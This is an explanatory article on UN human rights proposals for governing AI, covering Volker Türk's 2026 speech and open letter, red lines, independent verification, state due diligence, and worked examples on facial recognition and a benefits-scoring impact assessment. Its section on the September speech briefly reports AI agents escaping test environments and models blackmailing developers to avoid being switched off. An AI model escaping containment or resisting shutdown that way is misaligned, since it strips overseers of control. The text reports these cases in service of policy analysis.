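# UN human rights proposals for AI: independent verification, red lines and safeguards

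## What the UN human rights office has asked for

UN human rights officials have made requests about artificial intelligence (AI) to governments and to the companies that build AI systems. The best known date from September 2026. In a speech on 7 September and an open letter a week later, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for changes in how states and companies control AI. He wanted states to agree on red lines, which are limits that nobody may cross whatever the expected benefit. He also wanted independent verification, in which a developer's claims about its system are checked by a body that the developer does not control and cannot silence. He was mainly worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but his office has also worked on more ordinary systems, such as the software that governments use in policing and welfare.

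The phrase "UN human rights principles for AI" covers requests that officials have made in different places and to different people. There seems to be no single adopted text by that name. In February, when UN News (2026) interviewed Türk about an AI summit in India and asked which guardrails were urgent, he pointed to the testing of medicines as a model and wanted companies to assess how their systems would affect human rights. Three years earlier he had also called for regulation. A group of organisations backed that call in AUDRi's *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Call* (2023) and wanted governments to ban or suspend any AI that cannot operate within human rights law. The nearest things to an adopted text are two non-binding documents from other parts of the UN. The member states of UNESCO, its education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the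 ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly passed a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March 2024.

So the weight of each request depends on who made it, to whom, and in what kind of document.

### The office, the Council and the law behind them

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is the part of the UN's permanent staff that works on human rights. The General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner in 1993, and Türk, an Austrian lawyer, has held it since October 2022. His staff monitor what governments do, investigate abuses, publish reports and advise states on their laws when asked. They cannot fine companies, order parliaments to legislate or enter a data centre and demand test results. Money is also short. In the same speech of 7 September, Türk warned that underfunding endangers the UN committees that check whether states keep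 their human rights treaties. OHCHR is unlikely to test frontier models itself, and Türk did not propose that it should.

The Human Rights Council is a separate body of 47 states, which the General Assembly elects for three-year terms. They meet in Geneva at least three times a year to debate, appoint independent experts and commissions of inquiry, review every UN member's human rights record in turn, and adopt non-binding resolutions. Türk reports to the Council but has no vote in it. He opens its sessions with a survey of human rights problems around the world. His September speech was one of these surveys, and the states were not there to vote on the AI requests he made in it.

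A ban on weapons that kill without human involvement shows how the different kinds of document vary in legal force. Türk demanded such a ban in a speech on 7 September. His office could publish a report arguing that existing law already prohibits these weapons, and the Council could pass a resolution urging states to give them up. None of the three would itself prohibit a government from building the weapons. A treaty could, but only for the states that ratify it, and it would normally affect companies only once those states had passed national laws to carry it out. The non-binding documents still matter because negotiators borrow their wording and courts sometimes cite them when interpreting a treaty.

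The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), the founding text of human rights law, is a General Assembly resolution and was not legally binding when adopted. In 1966 the Assembly adopted two treaties that turned most of it into binding law, and both came into force ten years later. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers, among other things, life, privacy, free expression, fair trial and equality before the law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, food, housing, health and education. The United States and China, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, have signed both treaties, but the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second.

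Companies are parties to neither. The standard for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by business, companies should respect human rights, and victims must have a remedy. The principles create no legal duty for companies unless a state writes one into its own law.

### The speech of 7 September

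Türk's half-hour speech was mostly about war, repression and discrimination, with a small part on AI. He complained that everyone acknowledged the need to govern AI but few acted, and that delay suited the large technology companies. He recognized some progress, including the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and steps by the European Commission and South Korea. He said he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of its safety and security but did not say what evidence would count as such a guarantee.

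His first specific request was for red lines. In *HRC63*, the UN's recording and transcript of the speech, Türk (2026) says that "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" need to agree on them. "Those" could also include supply-chain companies, but the natural reading is that it means other countries. On that reading, he was addressing governments beyond the United States and China. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, so some governments that host no frontier developer have real leverage over those that do. Türk did not propose a specific red line, a deadline or a forum for the negotiation.

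The second request was for "independent verification", but he did not say who should verify what. Because the phrase comes straight after the red lines, he may have meant that somebody should check whether states and companies keep to them. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) took it to mean verification in place of companies' own reporting, and added that the industry has resisted this more consistently than anything else on the list. The two readings lead to different institutions. Checking whether a state keeps a treaty resembles arms control, with inspectors from outside the country, whereas checking whether a company's safety report is true is closer to a financial audit, which a national regulator could organise without any other government's agreement.

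The third request, addressed to companies, was for "much stronger collaboration on security within the industry". In AI, "security" usually means protecting a system from outsiders, such as thieves who want to copy a model or hackers who want to turn it against its users, while "safety" means preventing harm from the system itself. Türk had used both words together a few sentences earlier, so he may have meant only security here, but he may also have been using the words loosely. Either way, companies can do much of this without a new law, by warning each other of attacks or sharing what they learn from their own failures.

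He also promised to write to AI companies, urging them to take the steps already within their control. He said "we" need to consider the effects of AI on employment, democracy and the environment, which is too vague to be a request to anyone in particular.

The UN human rights chief used two examples to explain what makes advanced AI different. He considers an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers so that they will not switch it off. He did not attribute either example to a named system. Gizmodo's *UN human rights chief says a handful of men have almost unlimited* suggested that the first probably came from the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, and the second from research on blackmail that Anthropic had published the year before. If so, the examples are different kinds of evidence, because the escaped agents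 reached the computers of real organisations, while the blackmail took place in scenarios that researchers had staged to provoke it.

Turk also did not explain the existential risk. When reporters asked, a spokeswoman for his office spoke of failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to a Reuters report in The Nightly, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Those harms would be grave, but they fall well short of the end of humanity. Every request in the speech would make sense on the basis of those harms alone, even to a reader who rejects the claim of existential risk.

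Türk did not name any companies. In the transcript he speaks only of "a handful of men" with almost unlimited power over AI, and both Gizmodo and the Reuters report in The Nightly noted that he named nobody. The News International's *UN rights chief names 4 AI giants he says hold ‘almost unlimited power’* (2026) nevertheless reported that he had named Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Reuters report may well explain the mistake, because it lists the top AI companies straight after his words about the handful of men, and a reader could have taken the agency's list for his.

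The UN's own versions also differ, though less seriously. The transcript has slips such as doubled words. The cleaner text in UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, an edited package for broadcasters, gives the three requests in the same words but leaves out the existential risk and the remark about AI that is too powerful. Those lines are genuine, and Raja (2026) quoted them within two days in *UN*, a report for the Third World Network.

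### The open letter of 14 September

A week later Türk sent the promised letter to countries as well as AI developers, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the leading companies pace their work so that safeguards could catch up. Türk welcomed the proposal but wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to a UN news account republished by Global Issues as *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026).

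Most of the specific requests in the letter went to host states, where frontier AI companies are based. The first was that these governments require companies to report serious incidents. At present, much depends on whether a company chooses to disclose them. The public learned about the escapes from test environments at least partly because OpenAI and Anthropic announced them. If a developer had kept quiet about a similar failure, Türk might not have been able to mention it in his speech.

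The next proposal was verification of AI capabilities, which is narrower and clearer than the speech's reference to independent verification. Host states should find out what the models on their territory can do, so the verifier would be a government or someone working for one. A government laboratory that tests a company's model is independent of the company, provided that the company cannot choose the tests or suppress the results, but it is not independent of its own state. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American certificate about an American model, and vice versa, so such testing could support national regulation without doing much to reassure a rival state.

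Türk also asked host states to make human rights due diligence mandatory. This is the continuing duty to find, prevent, reduce and account for harm to people's rights. The Guiding Principles already include it as something companies should do, and a law would make it binding. There is precedent outside AI, as France has required due diligence of its largest companies since 2017. OHCHR published a report in 2026 on what due diligence means for AI.

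Türk's last request to host states concerned the United States and China, which he identified as the home of the companies "at the forefront". He wanted the two governments to align their rules so that rivalry between them would not set off a "race to the bottom". The worry is that if one government imposes costly tests and the other does not, developers under the stricter rules will fall behind or threaten to leave, and the stricter government will come under pressure to relax its rules.

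The letter, as quoted by The New Indian Express, calls on both states and companies to "mobilise urgently through multilateral fora" to govern frontier models on the basis of international human rights law.

Neither of these news accounts mentions red lines among the letter's requests, though the reporters may simply have left them out. Red lines, which opened the list a week before, require international agreement, as does alignment between two rivals, whereas the requests reported here need only a willing legislature. A host state could adopt incident reporting, capability testing and mandatory due diligence on its own, so a state that refuses them cannot blame the difficulty of making treaties.

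In the passages that Global Issues quoted, Türk wrote that host states have "a particular obligation" to make companies act responsibly, and that AI's risks should be measured mainly by their effects on human rights. He considered the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security to be under threat. Neither host state has accepted Covenant duties on all five. China has not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers life, privacy and security of the person, and the United States has not ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers food and health. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges a state towards people within its territory and jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how far that extends to people abroad whom one of its companies harms, such as somebody in Nairobi affected by a model running in Virginia. Türk's "obligation"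 is therefore easiest to defend as a moral claim, and as a legal claim about a state's own residents.

### The speech of 19 November

Two months later, at a human rights and technology event called RightsX, Türk said that AI was being run in a "medieval" way (Euronews, *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief*, 2026). He had spoken in September of a handful of men controlling AI, and he now said that five companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity.

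Any such figure is an estimate, because companies do not publish full inventories of their chips. Estimates rely on chip sales, financial filings and the size of data centres, and they vary with which chips are counted. The figure also measures ownership, and the owners of the hardware are not always the developers of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, both at the centre of the September argument, rent much of their computing power from larger technology companies. They could therefore be missing from the five, while a company that trained no frontier model could be among them. The figure supports the claim that ownership of the hardware is concentrated in a few companies, but it is weaker evidence of how many people decide what the most capable models may do, which was the complaint in September.

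The distinction has some practical use for a regulator. A government that wanted to know about every very large training run could ask a few data centre owners instead of finding every developer.

### Two kinds of red line

Türk did not say which red lines he wanted, and the term covers two kinds of rule. A red line on use bans using AI for a particular purpose. A red line on capability or behaviour bans building or running a system that can do, or does, a specified thing. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gave examples of both from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal signed by more than 200 public figures. Using AI to deploy lethal weapons or to impersonate a human would cross a red line on use. An AI that can develop chemical weapons, or that replicates itself without human intervention, would cross a red line on capability or behaviour.

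Under a ban on use, the rule-breaker is a person or institution with a purpose. Suppose a country bans social scoring, the rating of citizens on their general conduct, and a welfare ministry uses a model to score families and cut off benefits to those with low scores. Another office could still lawfully use the same model to translate letters, but a court can ask what the ministry did, to whom and why. Human rights lawyers are familiar with such questions because they have always judged what the powerful do to people. OHCHR's 2026 report on due diligence also focuses on uses. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office advised states to prohibit specific uses where nobody can effectively reduce the risks.

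A ban on capability applies much earlier. A developer could break it in a laboratory, before there is any victim and without meaning to, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The evidence would be a test result, so the rule can be no more reliable than the test. The ban is also more restrictive, because a model with the banned capability would be prohibited even for a hospital that wants to use it for something harmless.

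Red lines can also limit either a model's capabilities or its behaviour. A model that could copy itself to another server but has never done so would cross a red line on capability but not one on behaviour. In his remark about escapes and blackmail, Türk concluded from what a system did that it was too powerful, which does not quite follow. The same escape might show that the developer trained the model badly or built an insecure test environment. The remedy would then be better training or stronger containment, without any limit on the model's power. Which explanation a state believes will determine what kind of red line it is willing to sign.

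In the same speech, he supported a ban on autonomous weapons. This ban does not raise the same puzzle, because it is a red line on how AI is used. An army that sent a drone to kill without human involvement would break it, however crude the drone's software was.

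## The view that human rights law already limits AI

Many human rights lawyers would say that several red lines on the use of AI already exist and don't need to be negotiated, because human rights treaties restrict what governments may do to people, whatever tools they use. The ban on torture doesn't list instruments, so it covers new ones without amendment. Likewise, if the police may not jail people for their opinions, they may not do so with the help of software that chooses whom to jail.

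OHCHR took this position in its submission on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. It argued that countries from different regions have agreed on human rights standards and are "already legally bound" by them. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* similarly finds a "comprehensive foundation" for governing AI in international human rights law, domestic legislation and the country's founding treaty with the Māori.

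Governments have endorsed much of this. In 2023 the UN General Assembly recognised that some applications of new digital technologies "are not compatible with international human rights law". Its AI resolution of March 2024, which the United States proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote, asked states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate within that law. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI, again without a vote. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. In it the Council reaffirmed that international law applies to the design, use and governance of AI. The word "reaffirmed" means that states treated the law as already covering AI. Some of the resolution's requests are mild. It asks states to consider AI's effects on human rights when they write their own rules, and to take "appropriate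 measures" against the harmful ones. Yuval Shany, a law professor, describes the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* He welcomes it but thinks that it falls short in several ways.

Few governments, then, deny that the law applies, but they can still disagree about what it forbids. A court case is better evidence of that than a resolution. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) describes Dutch software that combined people's records on work, housing, education, benefits and health insurance to look for welfare fraud. The authorities aimed it at low-income and minority neighbourhoods. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it for infringing the right to privacy. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, and needed no law on AI. Their ruling was narrower than a red line, because they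 objected to this system's secrecy and weak safeguards and left the government free to try again with a better law.

### Absolute rights and rights that may be restricted

Some rights have no exceptions. Even in wartime, no government may torture or enslave anyone, or punish a person for holding an opinion, as distinct from expressing it. If a ministry used a model to infer from citizens' private messages who secretly opposes the government, and then detained those people, it could not defend itself by proving that the model is accurate or that the country is in danger. These absolute rights are the closest thing in existing law to a red line in Türk's sense, but they are few, and most AI systems do not come close to violating them.

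States may not suspend the right to life in an emergency, but the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids only "arbitrary" killing, and a police officer may sometimes lawfully shoot an attacker. This affects the argument about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, said that states should not develop and deploy such weapons unless it is clear that their use would respect the right to life. An army could claim to meet that condition, which falls short of the outright ban that Türk wants.

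The ban on discrimination is strict in another way, since a state may treat people differently for good and objective reasons, as when it pays pensions only to the old, but may not penalise them for their race or religion. OHCHR's 2021 report recommended banning AI systems that sort people on prohibited grounds, and social scoring by governments, because these uses "inherently conflict" with this rule. That claim is easier to accept for sorting by ethnicity than for social scoring. A score built from unpaid bills and traffic fines doesn't use ethnicity, so a lawyer would have to show that it disadvantages an ethnic group in practice, or challenge it on other grounds, such as privacy.

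Most disputes about AI concern rights that governments may restrict, including privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and freedom of movement. A restriction is lawful only if it passes every part of a test:

- Legality: a law must permit the measure and specify in detail when the authorities may use it. A police chief's decision to try out some new software is not enough.
- Legitimate aim: catching violent criminals counts, and silencing critics does not. Governments rarely fail here, since they can nearly always name a respectable aim.
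- Necessity: the measure must be able to achieve the aim, and if something less invasive would work equally well, the state has to use that instead.
- Proportionality: the harm to people's rights must not outweigh what the measure achieves.

In its 2021 report, OHCHR gave examples of disproportionate measures, such as requiring telecommunications companies to keep records of everybody's communications, and making biometric identification, such as a fingerprint or face scan, compulsory for welfare recipients who have no other way to claim. OHCHR added that a restriction must leave the essence of the right intact, and that states must consider the combined effect of their measures. For example, a city that already tracks phones and number plates must take that tracking into account when it assesses a new camera network.

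### A worked example: scanning faces in a crowd

Live facial recognition shows how the parts of this test work together. In a hypothetical example, police scan 100,000 faces at a railway station in a day, including those of 20 people on their wanted list. The system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, which sounds accurate.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
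|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | about 100 | about 118 |
| No alert | 2 | about 99,880 | about 99,882 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

About 100 of the 118 alerts, or roughly 85%, point to the wrong person. This is consistent with the error rate of one in a thousand, which is the chance that the system mistakenly flags a given passer-by. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which is 18 in 118, or about 15%. The two figures differ so much because the crowd contains 5,000 times as many people who are not wanted as people who are. If only two wanted people had come through the station, about 98% of the system's alerts would have been wrong.

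To show necessity, the police would first have to show that scanning helps at all, which the 18 possible arrests would do. Then they would have to consider the alternatives. Suppose that detectives could find 12 of the 20 people by visiting their last known addresses. OHCHR's version of the test requires a state to choose the less invasive method only if it would be just as effective. Because the visits would find fewer people than scanning, the police could still argue that they need the cameras. If the visits would also find 18, scanning is unlawful and no further analysis is needed.

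Proportionality requires weighing those arrests against about 100 wrong alerts and 100,000 people whose faces the police measured without suspecting them of anything. Much depends on the crimes, since a judge might accept this to catch 20 murderers but is very unlikely to accept it to collect 20 unpaid fines. Safeguards also matter, because if an officer compares the photographs before approaching anyone and rejects 80 of the wrong matches, the police stop 20 innocent people instead of 100. OHCHR wrote of predictive policing tools that an AI assessment alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, and an alert with a 15% chance of being right illustrates why.

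OHCHR also warned that small error rates can have a much greater effect at scale. With the same numbers every day, this one station would produce 36,500 false alerts a year.

The average can also hide discrimination. Suppose 30% of the travellers belong to an ethnic minority and receive 70 of the 100 false alerts. The system then wrongly flags about 0.23% of them, more than five times the rate of about 0.04% for everybody else. The police would have to justify that difference even if a court accepted the total of 100 false alerts.

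Better software would reduce the false alerts, but the police would still be scanning everyone. OHCHR is concerned about live recognition partly because it lets the authorities systematically identify and track people in public, which can deter them from joining a protest. A perfectly accurate system would make this identification and tracking more effective.

Applying the test still requires judgment, however. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. But the judges considered the deployments proportionate. They held that a negligible intrusion on one passer-by does not become weightier because many other people experience it. A court that followed this reasoning would give very little weight to the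 100,000 scans at the station. A year later OHCHR, applying much the same test, called on states to suspend the technology in public spaces. It is therefore too simple to claim that existing law already forbids live facial recognition, because the law sets the questions a government must answer and serious lawyers answer them differently.

### From the 2021 report to the 2026 report

OHCHR's 2021 report, published under Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, asked states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. ITPro covered it under the headline *UN high commissioner calls for ban on harmful AI tools*. The report's more specific demand was a moratorium on live biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until the authorities could show that they met privacy standards and that the technology had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. Such a moratorium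 puts the burden of proof on the authority that wants to use the system.

In a less noticed sentence of the same report, OHCHR wrote that a use of AI "should not be pursued further" if due diligence shows that it is incompatible with human rights because nobody has a meaningful way to reduce the harm. OHCHR made this recommendation to both governments and companies in 2021. Five years later, it based a legal argument about states on the same idea.

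The Human Rights Council requested a new study in July 2025, in its resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). OHCHR published the study on 18 June 2026 as A/HRC/62/33. According to García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the study's central argument is that states also owe due diligence under general international law, and have since long before AI. People usually discuss due diligence as something companies do to keep out of trouble.

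The oldest sources for this view are rulings about states that let their territory be used to harm other states. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada damaged farmland in the United States. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, to cause significant injury in another state, as UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* explains. OHCHR finds the case useful, probably because Canada had to answer for a company's fumes. The Corfu Channel case began when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Nobody proved that Albania had laid them, but the International Court of Justice concluded that it must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The judges described every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be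 used" against the rights of other states.

The newest source is a May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court described an "enhanced" due diligence, under which states must assess risks in advance with the best available science and provide independent monitoring, transparency and access to a remedy. García Salamanca reports that OHCHR applied this standard directly to AI. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion, which required states to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent serious environmental harm. Subedi (2025), in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, writes that the court "appears to have elevated" due diligence from a fairly soft principle to a powerful standard. This helps OHCHR's case, though both opinions are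 advisory and about the climate, and the extension to AI is OHCHR's own.

How far that step is needed depends on where the victim lives. Inside a country, the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already obliges the government to protect people from private companies as well as from its own officials, so a lawyer challenging a welfare algorithm hardly needs the smelter case. The old cases are most useful where the Covenant's reach is disputed, such as when a model running in one country harms somebody in another. Those cases concerned cross-border harm, although the injured party that brought the claim was a state.

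Under OHCHR's standard, the duty begins when states "know or ought to know" of a risk, so it is enough that the harm was foreseeable. This goes further than Corfu Channel, where the judges inferred that Albania actually knew. García Salamanca notes that governments can no longer claim to be surprised by biased algorithms or automated errors, because researchers have documented both. A ministry that buys fraud-detection software today ought to know about the Dutch case, whether or not anyone there has read the judgment. OHCHR also rejects the excuse that AI is too complicated to oversee. In its view, states must take more care because AI systems are opaque, affect whole populations at once, depend on huge amounts of personal data, and come from supply chains that run through many countries.

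The precautionary step follows from a state's duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The state must assess and reduce the known risks of a system before using it. If it cannot do so adequately in a sensitive area such as policing, border control, welfare or the military, due diligence may require it not to deploy the system. García Salamanca reads this as moving the burden of proof to the state, which has to show that a system is safe before anyone has to show that it did harm. If police at the imaginary railway station had never measured their error rates for different ethnic groups, that would be a reason to keep the cameras off, and they could not defend themselves by saying that nobody had found a problem.

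This chain has two weak points. First, due diligence requires reasonable care but does not guarantee a result, so a ministry that assesses a system properly and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily broken the law. Second, somebody has to decide that a risk cannot be reduced, and in practice that is often the government that wants the system, unless a court or an independent regulator can overrule it.

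### What companies owe

A common objection to relying on human rights law is that the treaties bind states, while private companies build nearly all frontier models. Under the UN Guiding Principles, which are meant to address this gap, a company's responsibility depends on its part in the harm. A company can cause harm directly, for instance if its own hiring software rejects women. It can contribute to harm, for instance by adapting face recognition for a police force that it knows will use it on protesters. Or it may only be linked to the harm, because a customer used its general-purpose model in a way that the terms of sale prohibit. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should help repair it, while one that is only linked to it should use whatever influence it has over the customer.

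A government can also be a company's customer or make demands of it. If officials ask for personal data in a way that violates human rights, OHCHR expects the company to use its leverage to resist or to limit the harm. That is a lot to expect of a company that needs the same government's permission to operate.

None of this binds companies by itself. The principles state that they create no new obligations in international law, and they accordingly refer to a "duty" for states but only a "responsibility" for companies.

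Some governments have begun to put the same expectations into law. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts that the Council appoints, reported on governments and companies that buy AI systems rather than build them. Its members said when presenting the report that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding AI laws, but with broad exceptions and no agreed definitions, according to ReliefWeb. The European Union adopted a directive on corporate due diligence in 2024 and has since narrowed it to the very largest companies.

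The obvious way to close the gap is a treaty on business and human rights, which states have been negotiating since 2014. The Council voted to begin the talks by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions. China voted in favour, while the United States and most or all of the European members voted against. The eleventh round, in October 2025, ended without an agreed text, and in 2026 there is still no treaty. Even with a treaty, an AI developer's obligations would depend on whether its host state joined, because the drafts would oblige states to regulate companies and make them liable.

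Defenders of the existing law have a good reply to the objection about states and companies, which is that most international law reaches private people through governments. The ban on slavery, for example, binds governments, which then prosecute traffickers. If a state has a duty to protect people from companies, it breaches that duty when it lets a developer endanger them. According to CADE's summary, the 2026 report applies this reasoning to the whole supply chain, from developers and data brokers to infrastructure owners.

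The article *Digital rights and the outer limits of international human rights law* places this in a wider trend of lawyers reading the treaties as requiring governments to regulate businesses actively and as protecting people beyond a state's borders. It also warns that these changes may make human rights law less politically acceptable. That seems right, because a government that ratified a treaty to restrain its own police may not agree that it also promised to supervise a technology company's customers abroad. The claim that states have already consented therefore becomes weaker as the reply relies more on new readings of old treaties.

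### Harm to groups and catastrophic harm

Human rights cases usually begin with a person who can show an injury, but AI can harm people who have no way to show it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people from one ethnic group apply for jobs through the same software, and that a flaw in it lowers their chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. About 200 of them lose an interview, but none can prove they were among the 200, because most applicants would not have been interviewed anyway. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm and uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections.

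The reply is that due diligence does not depend on finding a victim. OHCHR wants states to look for harms that affect groups or build up over time. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* cites examples from the 2026 report, including discrimination that becomes routine in a system and mass surveillance that discourages people from exercising their rights together. An assessor who compares interview rates across all 10,000 applicants would easily find the flaw. This answers the objection in principle, as long as a law requires someone to make the comparison and act on it. The English judges' refusal to multiply small intrusions suggests that a court may still be reluctant to add them up.

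Human rights law is harder to apply to catastrophic harm. The right to life is broad enough to cover it, and the Human Rights Committee set a precedent in 1984 when it called nuclear weapons one of the greatest threats to the right to life and said that states should prohibit their production, testing and possession. But the test for restrictions is of little use here, because it was made to judge things a government does to people whose effects a court can examine, such as scanning their faces. A company training a frontier model is not restricting anybody's rights, and the feared disaster may have a small probability that experts dispute.

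Due diligence fits better because it concerns risks. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, its host state would know, or ought to know, of a threat to life and would have to act. One could then argue that the precautionary step also applies, so that a model whose risk nobody can reduce must not be released. However, the sensitive areas that OHCHR singled out in 2026, from policing to warfare, are all government activities. Extending the step to a private laboratory requires a further argument, which has to address the lost benefits. The same model might speed up the search for new medicines, and people also have a right to health. Human rights law has no agreed method for weighing a probable medical benefit against a slight chance of mass death. A red line on capability would settle that question in advance for everyone, which a case-by-case test cannot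 do.

### Enforcement against an unwilling state

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin carried a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester through the Moscow metro. The police identified him from pictures on social media and arrested him in the metro a few days later, apparently with the help of live facial recognition. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The judgment was a clear statement of what existing law forbids, but Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention the year before and had passed a law against carrying out new judgments of the court.

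The 2026 report does not solve this problem. García Salamanca points out that OHCHR largely left unexplored how anyone would enforce these duties on a state that lacks the will or the technical ability to assess AI. The report's recommendations end by inviting states to use the office's advisory services, and they include no binding way to make states comply. Human rights law is even harder to enforce against the two main host states than it was against Russia. Neither is under the jurisdiction of a regional human rights court or has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. When the United States ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it also declared that people could not rely on the treaty directly in American courts.

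Supporters of the existing law can reply that a new treaty would face the same difficulty. A government that ignores the Covenant is unlikely to sign a strict agreement on AI, or to obey it. Existing law works in countries where judges can overrule ministers, as the Dutch and English cases show, and campaigners there can use it without waiting for negotiations. This reply is persuasive for AI that a government uses on its own residents, but less so for frontier models, where a few states decide on behalf of people elsewhere who cannot take them to court. A new agreement on those models could add things the Covenants lack, such as a precise limit and inspectors to check it, but only if the host states let the inspectors in.

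## Safeguards for people affected by AI decisions

Most government software that scores or sorts people is allowed but can cause harm. A city may lawfully use it to look for mistakes in benefit payments, for example, but a family it wrongly flags can lose its rent money. For such uses, UN human rights bodies recommend safeguards that begin before a government buys a system and continue after it has done harm. An agency should first assess how the system could affect people's rights, then write conditions into the supplier's contract and list the system in a public register. Once the system is running, officials should review its results, and the people affected should get notice, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. If the decision was wrong, they should get a remedy, such as repayment or compensation.

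The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommended most of these safeguards in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), its UN Human Rights Council report on the public and private purchase of AI. The group found that governments had mostly studied the effects of their AI systems only after harm had occurred.

### An impact assessment from start to finish

A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of how a system could affect people's rights. An agency carries it out before using the system and repeats it during use. One of the most detailed methods is HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and whose court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the method and long lists of risk factors with examples. Using HUDERIA is voluntary for states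 and companies.

An imaginary city pays housing benefit to 50,000 households. About 2,000 of them receive too much, mostly because they forgot to report a change in income. The city wants software that learns from old investigations and ranks households by their risk of overpayment. Each year, staff would investigate the 2,000 highest-ranked households and suspend their payments during the investigation, for about two months.

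The assessment starts with scoping, in which a team with technical and legal knowledge describes the system's purpose, its data, the people it could affect and the role humans will play. The team then looks for anything about the system or its setting that makes harm more likely. One likely source is the data from old investigations. If inspectors used to visit migrant neighbourhoods more often, they will have found more errors there, and the software will learn to treat migrants as risky even if they make no more mistakes than anyone else.

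At the end of this stage, the team decides whether the system needs a fuller assessment and whether the city should build it at all. The Council of Europe provides a list of "zero questions" for the second decision. They include whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the office has the staff and money to manage the risks. For example, a reminder to report new income might prevent many overpayments without scoring anybody. The imaginary city decides to continue, but to test a reminder alongside the software.

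Next, the team consults the people the system would affect. Its members should first think about their own blind spots, since officials who have never lived on benefits might consider a two-month delay only a nuisance. At a meeting, recipients explain that they would miss the rent by the second month. Seasonal workers add that their income fluctuates every year, which the software could mistake for concealment. The technical documents would have revealed neither problem. But consultation is optional under HUDERIA, so a city in a hurry could skip it and still claim to have followed the method.

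The team then rates the severity and probability of each possible harm separately. Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is for a person who suffers it, scope is how many people it affects and for how long, and reversibility is how far the city could restore those people to their earlier position.

Suppose a trial on past claims shows that 500 of the 2,000 top-scoring households had been overpaid and the other 1,500 had not. The software finds far more overpaid households than random selection, which would find only about 80 in a sample of 2,000. But it would also stop payments to 1,500 correctly paid households, about 3% of the total. If migrants make up a fifth of correctly paid households but half of those 1,500, their risk of losing payments by mistake is about 8%, compared with 2% for everyone else.

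The Council of Europe leaves it to the authority or the project team to decide how to combine the ratings, and their choice can change the outcome. For example, a team that simply multiplied seriousness by the number of people affected could give thousands of late letters more weight than 20 evictions.

For each harm, the team looks for a countermeasure in a set order of preference. It should avoid the harm if possible, otherwise reduce it, then restore the people affected, and compensate them only where nothing else works. The result might look like this:

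| Area of concern | What could go wrong | Rating | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and social security | Correctly paid households lose two months of benefit | Serious; 1,500 households a year; hard to reverse after an eviction | Keep paying during the investigation |
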